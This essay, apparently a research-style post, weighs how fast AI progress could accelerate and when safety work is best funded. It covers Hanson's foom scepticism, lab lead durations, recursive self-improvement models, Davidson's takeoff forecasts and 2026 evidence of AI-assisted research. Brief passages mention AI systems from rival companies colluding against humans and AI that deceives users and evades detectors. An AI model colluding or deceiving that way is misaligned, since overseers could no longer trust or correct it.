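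I think Christiano argued better than Yudkowsky about chimpanzees, and Alexander was persuaded that the analogy shouldn't count for much. The prediction about output is still unresolved, because the world economy hasn't yet doubled in either four years or one. Even if Yudkowsky turned out to be clearly right, we still wouldn't know whether one project would outgrow the rest of the world, since several companies might find the missing piece within weeks of each other.

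### How long a lead lasts

Hanson wrote in 2022 that machine-learning systems were relatively close in ability, and in his 2023 Quillette essay he expected the best AIs in each area to have many similarly able competitors. The record since mostly supports him. The research institute Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 changes in the capability lead from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

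If having the best model let a company build the next one much faster than its rivals could, each lead would tend to last longer than the one before, and eventually nobody else would catch up. But the lead changed seventeen times in under two and a half years, which suggests that, at least until mid-2026, any advantage the leaders got from their own models was too small to keep them ahead.

Companies and researchers without access to the leaders' methods haven't been far behind either. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose trained weights anybody can download, trailed closed ones by about four months. Shapira's podcast episode page, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, links to a piece in which Anthropic discusses the spread of advanced cyber capabilities through GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Four months is not much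 time if Hanson's scenario requires a project to keep its key innovation from everybody else.

This evidence covers only models that outsiders can test, which is a serious gap. The same page links to a Guardian report that Google had rolled out a new Gemini model but restricted access to it over safety concerns. OpenAI has also done striking work in mathematics with an unreleased model ("OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released", The Next Web, October 2026). If an open model is four months behind a company's released models, and the company holds its next model back for three months, its real lead is seven months, but outsiders would still see a gap of four.

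When companies hold models back, public rankings become a less reliable warning that one company is about to gain a large lead. That company would have good commercial reasons to keep its best system for its own researchers. Holding models back doesn't by itself put one company far ahead, since its rivals may have unreleased models too.

The data also can't rule out Hanson's original scenario, in which a small team has an idea that nobody else has thought of. Such a team wouldn't appear in any ranking until it succeeded. Today's leaders are large companies with enormous computing budgets, so if one of them did pull ahead, it would have been "initially small" only compared with the world economy.

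### What two months are worth

A two-month lead can be trivial or decisive, depending on how fast AI capability is growing. If capability doubles once a year, a developer two months ahead of all its rivals has a system about 12% more capable than theirs, because 2^(2/12) is about 1.12. If capability doubles twice a month, the same lead spans four doublings, and the developer's system is 16 times as capable.

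To outgrow the rest of the world, the developer must produce more than all its rivals combined, so its share of the world's resources also matters. Suppose it has 10% of the computing power used for AI, and its output is computing power multiplied by capability. At the slow rate, the developer's output is 0.1 × 1.12, or about 0.11, against 0.9 for everyone else. At the fast rate, its output is 0.1 × 16, or 1.6, which is more than everyone else's combined.

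The table gives the pace at which a two-month lead becomes enough, for developers of different sizes.

| Share of computing power | How many times better its system must be | Capability must double about every |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 50 days |
| 10% | 9 | 19 days |
| 0.1% | 999 | 6 days |

The model is crude. It assumes that rivals stay exactly two months behind, but they might narrow the gap by hiring the leader's staff, stealing its AI model or copying its methods. The leader might also run short of computing power or have to wait for physical experiments that can't be sped up. But a developer that speeds up before its rivals do could extend its two-month lead.

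Still, I find the last row of the table reassuring about Hanson's scenario, because a small team would need an absurd rate of progress to overtake the world on a two-month lead. The first row is much less reassuring, because it describes a company that already has a large share of the world's computing power. That company would need a rate far beyond anything on record, but one that people who expect AI to speed up AI research can take seriously. So the main way a local explosion could still happen may be that a general acceleration turns one large company's ordinary lead into a decisive one.

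A close race also protects people only if the competitors keep one another in check. Yudkowsky has suggested that advanced AI systems from different companies might instead merge or cooperate against humans. Hanson calls this quite implausible. If Yudkowsky were right, it would matter little which system was seven weeks ahead.

### Hanson since 2023

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has changed his position much. Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, observes that roughly the first two thirds of the book tell the story that Yudkowsky's circle was already telling between 2005 and 2008. Hanson restated his position in March 2023, in *AI Risk Again*, after ChatGPT had alarmed many of the people he followed.

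He accepts there that foom is logically possible, but repeats his complaint that people greatly overestimate its likelihood. The closest precedents he can find are the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each may have come from a single innovation, but those were the three biggest innovations in human history. In each case, large parts of the relevant world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly wiped out the rest.

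Whether a small part of the world has ever outgrown the rest depends on who counts as part of "the world that mattered". Farming societies displaced many foragers, and humans have driven other species to extinction. For the losers, a small part of the world did grow at everyone else's expense. Hanson can fairly answer that this took thousands of years, and that other species couldn't watch for threats or organise against them, whereas people can if they have time.

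Extrapolating from past trends, Hanson expects the next great acceleration to take about a decade to get going. He thinks that is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal that an AI has the wrong goals, though he admits that a second, still faster transition might follow within a year or two. He also notes that bursts of anxiety about automation have come roughly every thirty years since the 1930s, each after some impressive demonstrations, and that predictions of the end of human labour were wrong each time. This history is a reason to discount excitement about demonstrations, but it can't show that current systems resemble the earlier ones.

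In the *Quillette* essay a month later, he added that three features of the scenario are each quite rare: a very lumpy advance, a technique that improves abilities broadly, and a powerful technique that one project keeps secret for long. These features probably aren't independent, though. A larger and broader advance could work faster, so the project would need to keep it secret for less time.

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind. Evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates would particularly influence him. He also wanted someone to track the automation of American jobs as a rough gauge of AI progress.

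A few days after publishing the 2023 post, Hanson added a note saying that training a language model on enough data might produce human performance at many tasks, but that a system couldn't even attempt foom unless it was highly competent at designing and testing alternative architectures. AI systems now do part of this work at more than one company. Hanson's precondition is therefore closer to being met than it was in 2023, but no single company has this ability to itself.

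## Fast AI progress across the whole industry

Several companies' AI systems now do part of the work of designing their successors. If this speeds up every company by about the same amount, none of them pulls ahead and Hanson's scenario never starts, but governments and safety researchers could still run out of time. Suppose five developers stay within two months of one another while the industry makes ten years of progress, at the old rate, every year. A rule that takes three years to write would then be thirty years out of date when it is finished.

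The process behind this is usually called recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through many AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, as long as the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. It rejects the picture, suggested by the name, of a single program editing itself. The parts of the loop don't all have to belong to one project.

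### Why a "slow" takeoff is fast

In 2018, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, and he predicts that this will happen. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The definition covers only the order of these doublings, not when they happen or how many developers take part.

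An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with just under 5% at the fifteen-year doubling time that Hanson estimated in 2014. A takeoff would count as slow if world output doubled between January 2030 and January 2034, then doubled again by January 2035, making the world economy four times as large in five years.

For AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo searched history for anything faster by this standard, meaning times when output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled over a period four times as long. He found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the earlier one are sparse. So even the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

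The term "slow takeoff" has confused people. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* describes its author's long-held assumption that a slow takeoff takes more calendar time. Christiano describes something closer to a smooth takeoff, which could easily bring powerful AI sooner, because moderately good AI would speed up research for years before anyone had AI that could do all of it.

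In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compares the two views by how quickly physical technology would advance once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view, AI first becomes vastly superhuman, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months or even days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate factories and chip production, so the world takes a few years to become unrecognisable. She suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect neither and think automating science would speed it up only modestly.

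### When AI does the research

Cotra's fast and slow views both depend on a feedback loop in which better AI does more AI research and so improves AI further. A standard equation from the economics of innovation shows when such a loop speeds up and when it fades.

Let *A* be the level of AI software. It doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train a system of the same ability. Let *E* be research effort. Then

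*dA/dt = cE^λA^(1−β)*

The left-hand side is the rate at which software improves, and *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress; if it is lower, doubling the effort helps less, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

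Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *cE^λA^(−β)*. If β is above zero and effort stays constant, growth slows. This has been normal in technology. Riley Harris, summarising the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites one leading estimate that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at their famous pace only because companies spent far more on research.

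If AI does the research, better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort rises with *A*. In the simplest case, effort is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A^(λ−β)*. The growth rate then rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

If λ − β = 0.2, the growth rate of *A* rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, each time *A* doubles, so each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes ten and a half months and the third about nine. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take 5.8 years. The next ten take 17 months, and the ten after that take four months. In the equation, *A* becomes infinite after 7.7 years. Real software has limits, so the equation must stop being accurate before then, but it might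 hold for long enough to matter.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that completely automating AI research isn't enough for an intelligence explosion if ideas get harder to find too quickly. With λ − β = −0.2, for example, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, even though AI does all the research. This qualifies the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

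Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but researchers can roughly estimate their ratio from past data. If software has improved at a steady rate while effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) made this comparison using the number of human researchers to measure effort. They found that software had probably grown faster than effort, which implies that λ is greater than β and progress would accelerate.

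### Too few chips

The simple case leaves out AI researchers' need for chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, which again gives a difference of 0.2. If research effort depends equally on AI labour and computing power for experiments, and the supply of chips is fixed, effort grows only with the square root of *A*. The exponent falls to 0.35 − 0.5, or −0.15. Each doubling then takes about 11% longer than the last, so software progress slows down instead of accelerating into an explosion.

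Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments as *A* rises. If so, this restores much of the acceleration. They also argue that more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs, which can take months. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in very large models. Without more computing power for training, the same kind of research might achieve much less.

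An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose half the computation needed to build a model goes to processes that AI can keep improving, and half to processes it can't. Even if AI cut the first half to nothing, building a model would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of model training than others.

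### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to forecast the length of a takeoff, meaning the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of it. At the 20% mark, AI could already add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

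Davidson measured the distance between these points in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. He guessed that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible. He roughly estimated that closing the gap would take eight years without any help from AI. A more careful model of human investment, with additional bottlenecks, gave twelve years. Adding AI's contributions to research and economic growth cut this to five. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years.

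| Years from 20% to 100% automation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Davidson's own estimate, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own estimate, AI software and hardware research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The periods for AI research are longer because they start earlier. Davidson thought AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI could be doing most AI research by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive work. He expected AI to then go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year.

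Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where every millimetre of the slope is continuous with the next. Three years is also a short time for lawmaking. The European Union's AI Act took just over three years to go from the Commission's proposal, in April 2021, to entering into force.

Davidson's forecast comes from a model with sixteen main parameters and about fifty more, and Alexander described every number in it as at best an educated guess. He had trouble removing the intelligence explosion by changing one setting at a time, unless he made AI workers much worse at working in parallel or at replacing human labour. Switching to the model's preset "conservative" values also removed it. The model leaves out data as an input and ignores delays in deploying AI, both of which could make takeoff slower than it predicts. The range in the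 table is therefore more useful than the median.

In their 2025 report, Eth and Davidson consider a narrower and faster possibility, in which AI can do everything a remote worker at an AI company does and the number of chips then stays fixed. They conclude that software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating and produce dramatically more advanced systems within months.

A sample calculation from Davidson's earlier work, which Alexander quotes, shows how "months" is possible. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double the quality of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose it takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI can do the research. The chips that trained such an AI might be able to run 100 million copies of it. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million copies gives about two weeks, and Davidson's estimate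 is about a month. This works only if the copies can work in parallel without waiting their turn to run experiments.

Eth and Davidson stress that this doesn't require a discontinuity, because ordinary software improvements speed up further improvements. Much of Hanson's argument about lumpy progress therefore doesn't apply to Forethought's work. But Forethought's argument could still fail if chips or data are scarce.

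Widespread automation could also matter more than complete automation in one field. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here means the point at which growth in the equations becomes infinite, as in the example with λ − β = 0.2. It indicates very rapid acceleration in the model and is not a forecast of when a real event will happen.

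### What 2026 has shown so far

AI companies are using AI much more in their own research than they did at the start of 2026. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, its AI system Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February to about $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

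These figures measure how much the companies use AI, and are much weaker evidence of how quickly their models are improving. In one of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

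AI can save researchers a lot of time while speeding up progress only modestly. Suppose a research project is half coding and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project still takes 62.5% as long as before, so research is only 1.6 times as fast. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve, with more repetition and waste as companies add agents.

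Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test whether the feedback loop sustains itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Under their central assumptions, if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%, progress would accelerate even with no growth in human labour or computing power. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

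Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained about 16 points. The sixteenth root of four is about 1.09, so each point added roughly 9% to their productivity, well below the threshold. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point seems to have been rising. The paper therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

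The threshold is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. It is based on AI software becoming three times as efficient every year, but the same paper lists a newer estimate of tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the feedback loop exceeds. However, if Claude had in fact only doubled the engineers' productivity, each point would have added about 4%, which is below both thresholds. Because these inputs are so uncertain, the result is weak evidence that no explosion is under way, and weaker evidence about 2027.

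Forecasters were divided even before this year's figures. In an August 2025 study by the research group METR, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they were made nine months apart and partly because an AI could build its successor and still have to wait for chips. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses.

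If AI progress still needs many more chips, political resistance to data centres might slow the whole industry, even if no AI company chooses to slow down. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

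Amodei's argument doesn't depend on one small project outgrowing the rest of the world. Coordinating the pace of several companies would have little point if only one could ever matter. In July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had also called for action on the speed of development, and in September a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers raised similar concerns. Safety incidents during the summer added to the pressure, but the case for controlling the pace rests largely on how little time people would have to respond.

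This argument's popularity in 2026 is a problem for anyone who still describes foom as the main reason for concern, but it doesn't prove the argument right. Amodei also runs one of the leading companies, which could benefit if an agreement on pace kept its rivals from catching up. The promise to admit outside evaluators is more persuasive than the essay because it places a burden on Anthropic itself.

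### Speed and the three tests

Fast AI progress could do great harm only in combination with something else that can go wrong, such as misaligned AI or a war. If AI cured most diseases within a year, the world would be changing extremely fast, but most people would be delighted. Speed makes these dangers worse because people have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to leave less time for safeguards against misaligned AI, and worry that laws and regulators would fall behind.

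The harm would fall largely on outsiders. A company that develops AI faster keeps much of the profit, while everyone has less time to adapt. Developers have recently held the lead only briefly, so a company that stopped for three months to improve its safeguards could expect a rival to pass it. Even a company whose managers would like the whole industry to slow down therefore has a reason to keep going. Hanson's preferred remedies, liability and insurance, would also work less well here. Courts can take years to settle a case, and insurers set their prices partly from past losses, which would be a poor guide to the risks of systems that did not exist the year before.

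The case for early leverage depends on whether people could wait until the acceleration had visibly started. Suppose that negotiating a treaty and building the means to verify it would take six years. In more than a fifth but fewer than half of Davidson's simulations, governments that started when AI could automate 20% of cognitive work would finish before it could automate all of it. Starting earlier would be much safer. This argument doesn't apply to work that takes a month, or to work that AI could soon do better than people.

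Hanson would reject the three-year figure, since he expects the acceleration to take about a decade to begin. More than 80% of Davidson's simulations finish sooner than that. Hanson relies on the pace of earlier economic transitions, while Davidson tries to model what is different about this one. Davidson's model is long and full of guesses, so it isn't automatically more reliable than a short historical comparison. But the earlier transitions may be a poor guide, because employers then couldn't copy workers by the million. Giving Davidson's view a substantial probability is enough to make work on AI risk urgent.

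Part of the older case for early work does disappear if fast progress isn't local. If several developers can observe one another's failures and no single AI is stronger than all its rivals, nobody has to get everything right on the first attempt. The start of an industry-wide acceleration would also be easier to see than a breakthrough in one secretive laboratory, because researchers can track the gain per index point and governments can demand the figures that companies don't publish. Hanson's calculation of a 0.5% chance every year, for an event that might come at any moment, therefore has little relevance here.

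World output would be a poor warning sign, however. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI might improve very quickly at algorithms, mathematics and software while most businesses noticed little change. AI research could then become too fast for people to supervise before Christiano's four-year doubling had begun. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would also make rules based on counting chips outdated, and that governments would need to monitor what companies are running internally.

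An explosion that begins across the industry may become local. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. If the explosion also involves chip design and manufacturing, they expect it to spread power across many industries and countries, and it might start more gradually. So a software explosion, which would leave people the least time to respond, is also the type most likely to become local.

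## When work done now is worth more than work done later

A rapid acceleration in AI research would leave people little time to respond once it began, but that is a weak reason to prepare this year if it begins in 2120. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives and will deserve a fair amount of effort at some point. He thinks that point is a long way off and that most of the money is better saved until then.

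### Hanson's case for waiting

His main reason is that people will know more later. In 2019 nobody could tell him how a powerful AI system would be structured, how it would fit into the economy, or on what terms people would buy and deal with it. He adds in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how those systems do concrete tasks. For example, an engineer who had never seen a car might guess that fast vehicles would crash, but would struggle to design a seat belt.

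Waiting also makes the money go further, because a foundation that invests its funds in the meantime can pay for more research later.

Hanson also worries that if many people warn about AI long before it is an acute problem, the public may learn to dismiss such warnings as scaremongering, even when they are correct. This is a better argument against publicity than against research, since a mathematician could work on alignment for twenty years without issuing any public warnings. But research needs funding, and people who ask for it usually have to explain why the problem is urgent.

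Hanson would wait to build a field of AI safety research until shortly before people need it. To show why, he asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with today's problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy.

Waiting to work on nuclear risk would have been a terrible idea in 1939, because chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom a few weeks before the year began and the United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years later. Hanson accepts that it makes sense to build a field if that takes roughly as long as the time left until people need it. He objects to getting the timing wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand. So the comparison with the year 1000 only helps someone who already has a rough idea of how far away AI is.

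### What a saved dollar buys

If savings grow at a real rate *r*, a dollar becomes (1 + *r*)^*n* dollars after *n* years. Spending on work now is therefore better than saving for later work only if it achieves more than (1 + *r*)^*n* times as much per dollar. At 5% a year, work done now would have to be more than 4.3 times as effective as work done in thirty years, but only 1.16 times as effective as work done in three.

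These figures are probably a little high. Most of the money will go on researchers' salaries, which also tend to rise. If salaries grow 2% a year faster than prices, thirty years of saving buys 2.4 times as much research, not 4.3 times.

The calculation also takes for granted that savers get to spend their money in time. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that dangerous AI arrives within five years, before they have spent anything. A dollar grows to $1.28 over that period but is useful in only four cases out of five, so it is worth $1.02 on average. Almost the whole benefit of saving has gone. (This slightly flatters early work, some of which would also be unfinished when the AI arrived.)

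A fund also can't easily buy three years' worth of research in one year, because good researchers are scarce. Suppose output is proportional to the square root of each year's spending, and a fund receives $10 million a year for three years. If it spends the money as it comes in, it gets 3 × √10, or about 9.5 units of research. If it saves the money at a 5% annual return and spends everything in the third year, it gets √31.5, or about 5.6 units.

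*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) combines considerations like these in one model. A single funder decides each year how much to spend on safety research and how much on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, and the funder doesn't know when AGI will come.

In most versions of the model, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year. The best rate is highest for a hard safety problem with AGI expected around 2030, and is still about 5% or 6% if AGI is expected around 2050. In 2022, the funders who cared about AI risk were spending at most 3%.

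The model supports urgency less than those percentages suggest. Cook and Corlouer compared the best schedule with spending a steady 4% a year. The best schedule was 39% better for a problem of medium difficulty with AGI around 2030. For a hard problem with AGI around 2050, it was less than 2% better, so a funder would lose almost nothing by spending slowly.

Cook and Corlouer also tried giving the funder a warning that AGI was about to arrive. If the funder could spend a tenth of its money in the last six months before AGI, it did 36% better than with no warning. The warning raised the recommended rate of earlier spending, which they found a little surprising. Someone who agrees with Hanson might expect it to favour saving instead.

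All of this depends on their guesses about growth and diminishing returns. They assumed that the funder's capital would grow by 20% a year at first, falling to 8.5% over ten years. This smooth growth rate leaves out the risk that a funder suddenly collapses. The funders they had in mind included the FTX Foundation, whose parent company went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

### Why the kind of work matters

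Some kinds of work on AI risk keep their value over time much better than others. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described one general reason to work later and four to work sooner.

The reason to work later is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then find that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that another part of the AI problem mattered more, that regulation would have been more useful, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. This is Hanson's argument about knowledge, and Ord took it seriously enough to think it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done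 later.

Course setting means finding out that an effort is going in the wrong direction and redirecting it. Suppose a foundation plans to spend $10 million a year for twenty years on a safety technique that won't work. If a study reveals this after one year, the foundation can redirect $190 million, compared with only $10 million if the study comes after nineteen years.

Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean anything that makes a person or organisation more capable for a long time with little further effort or money, not AI rewriting itself. For example, a student who wants to work on AI safety should learn machine learning at the start of her career, because she will then have more years to use it. Gaining political influence and making a safety organisation less likely to collapse are also worth more when done early, for the same reason.

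Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord's simplest example is investment, which he expected to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. He thought recruiting people could do far better while those most easily interested were still easy to reach, and that one early hour of recruiting might well produce a hundred later hours of work. In AI safety, a researcher who spends a year supervising students gets less of her own research done but may train several people who can then supervise others.

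Serial depth matters when work has to happen in order. To catch an AI that deceives its users, researchers might first have to learn how a network represents what it believes, then build a detector, then test it on systems that are trying to evade it. Because each step depends on the one before, even a hundred people couldn't do all three at once. Ord was least sure about this consideration. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, so it may not justify starting decades ahead.

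Hanson and Ord therefore agree about much of the technical research and disagree mainly about field building, which Hanson would leave until just before people need the field. But a field that grows by 20% a year takes 25 years to go from ten researchers to a thousand, and even at 50% a year it takes more than eleven, so field building may have to start long before the field is needed. Hanson could fairly answer that a field grows much faster once the problem is obvious and the money arrives. Ord would see a risk in that, because very fast growth can change a movement's values or make it fall apart.

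Ord also made exceptions for some early technical research. It can show whether a risk is real, win academic respect for the subject, and stop a movement from becoming so abstract that nobody wants to join. He recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth "over the next decade" and doing more specific research after that. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule the time for more specific research has begun.

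### The scenarios only present-day people can work on

Ord's argument treats the date of AI as roughly known. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked what changes if the date is very uncertain. He considered two cases, one in which AI comes within twenty years and one in which it comes in the fifty years after that.

If AI comes later, many people who are now children will have time to work on making it safe. If it comes soon, almost nobody except those already working can help. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. The more work a problem will get in total, the less an extra unit of work is then worth. Suppose the problem will get 100 researcher-years of work if AI comes soon and 1,000 if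 it comes later. One more researcher-year adds 1% to the first total and 0.1% to the second, so it raises the chance of solving the problem about ten times as much if AI comes soon.

He put this into a formula for the value of an extra unit of work on the soon problem, *S*, relative to the later one, *L*:

*v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)*

Here *p* is the probability of facing each problem, *n* is how relevant present work will be, and *r* is the total effort that each problem will receive. He asked colleagues for estimates. By their median estimates, the soon problem was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, present work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and the later problem would receive ten times as much total effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable even though that problem was less likely, because so few people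 would ever work on it.

A second model, in which work attracts further work, reversed the result. In this model, someone who raises today's total by 1% keeps it 1% higher permanently, so the comparison depends on the amount of past work rather than future work. The median estimate was that people had already done three times as much work on the later problem, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, in favour of the later problem.

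Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. In the first model, combining the lowest answers to each question gives an estimate of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. He reasonably concluded that neither kind of work was vastly better than the other, and that people might be neglecting scenarios in which AI comes soon. He suspected that this was partly due to pride, because someone who spends twenty years preparing for a scenario with a 1% chance of happening will probably look foolish afterwards.

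Both models compare two ways of working now, whereas Hanson would rather save. Thirty years of growth at 5% multiplies the money for the later problem by 4.3, which more than cancels an advantage of 3.3. On the odds that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave in 2015, then, Hanson could have accepted the first model and still kept his money in the bank. If the two periods were equally likely and nothing else changed, the same formula would give 15, and he would have to spend it. (Far more people work on AI safety now, so the tenfold difference in effort may well have shrunk.)

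### A century, or a year

The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on when AI will arrive. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He relied on an estimate he had made in 2012 from what AI practitioners said about their own rate of progress. In surveys, AI researchers typically estimated 40 or 50 years. Hanson distrusted those answers because the dates researchers gave for most people losing their jobs were about twice as far away as the dates they gave for computers being able to do almost everything.

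That inconsistency is awkward, but it doesn't show that the later date is right for AI, because employers may take a long time to adopt a technology that already works. The earlier date is more relevant to someone who is worried about what AI can do rather than how many people it has replaced.

The newest forecasts put some important milestones about a year away, largely because of one report. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026, though human researchers were still in control. This is much better evidence of an acceleration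 than figures on how often Anthropic's staff use Claude.

The evidence still covers one company over one year. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes the report harder for others to check.

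Five days later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

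In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The November change was much larger. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as big as the one they now infer from METR's report. Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish why the model had been wrong. They checked their new forecast against several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but most of these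 also relied on data from Anthropic. They wrote the post quickly and warn that it may contain errors. The 2027 date isn't settled, but a forecast like this from people with a serious model is hard to reconcile with a confident "at least a century".

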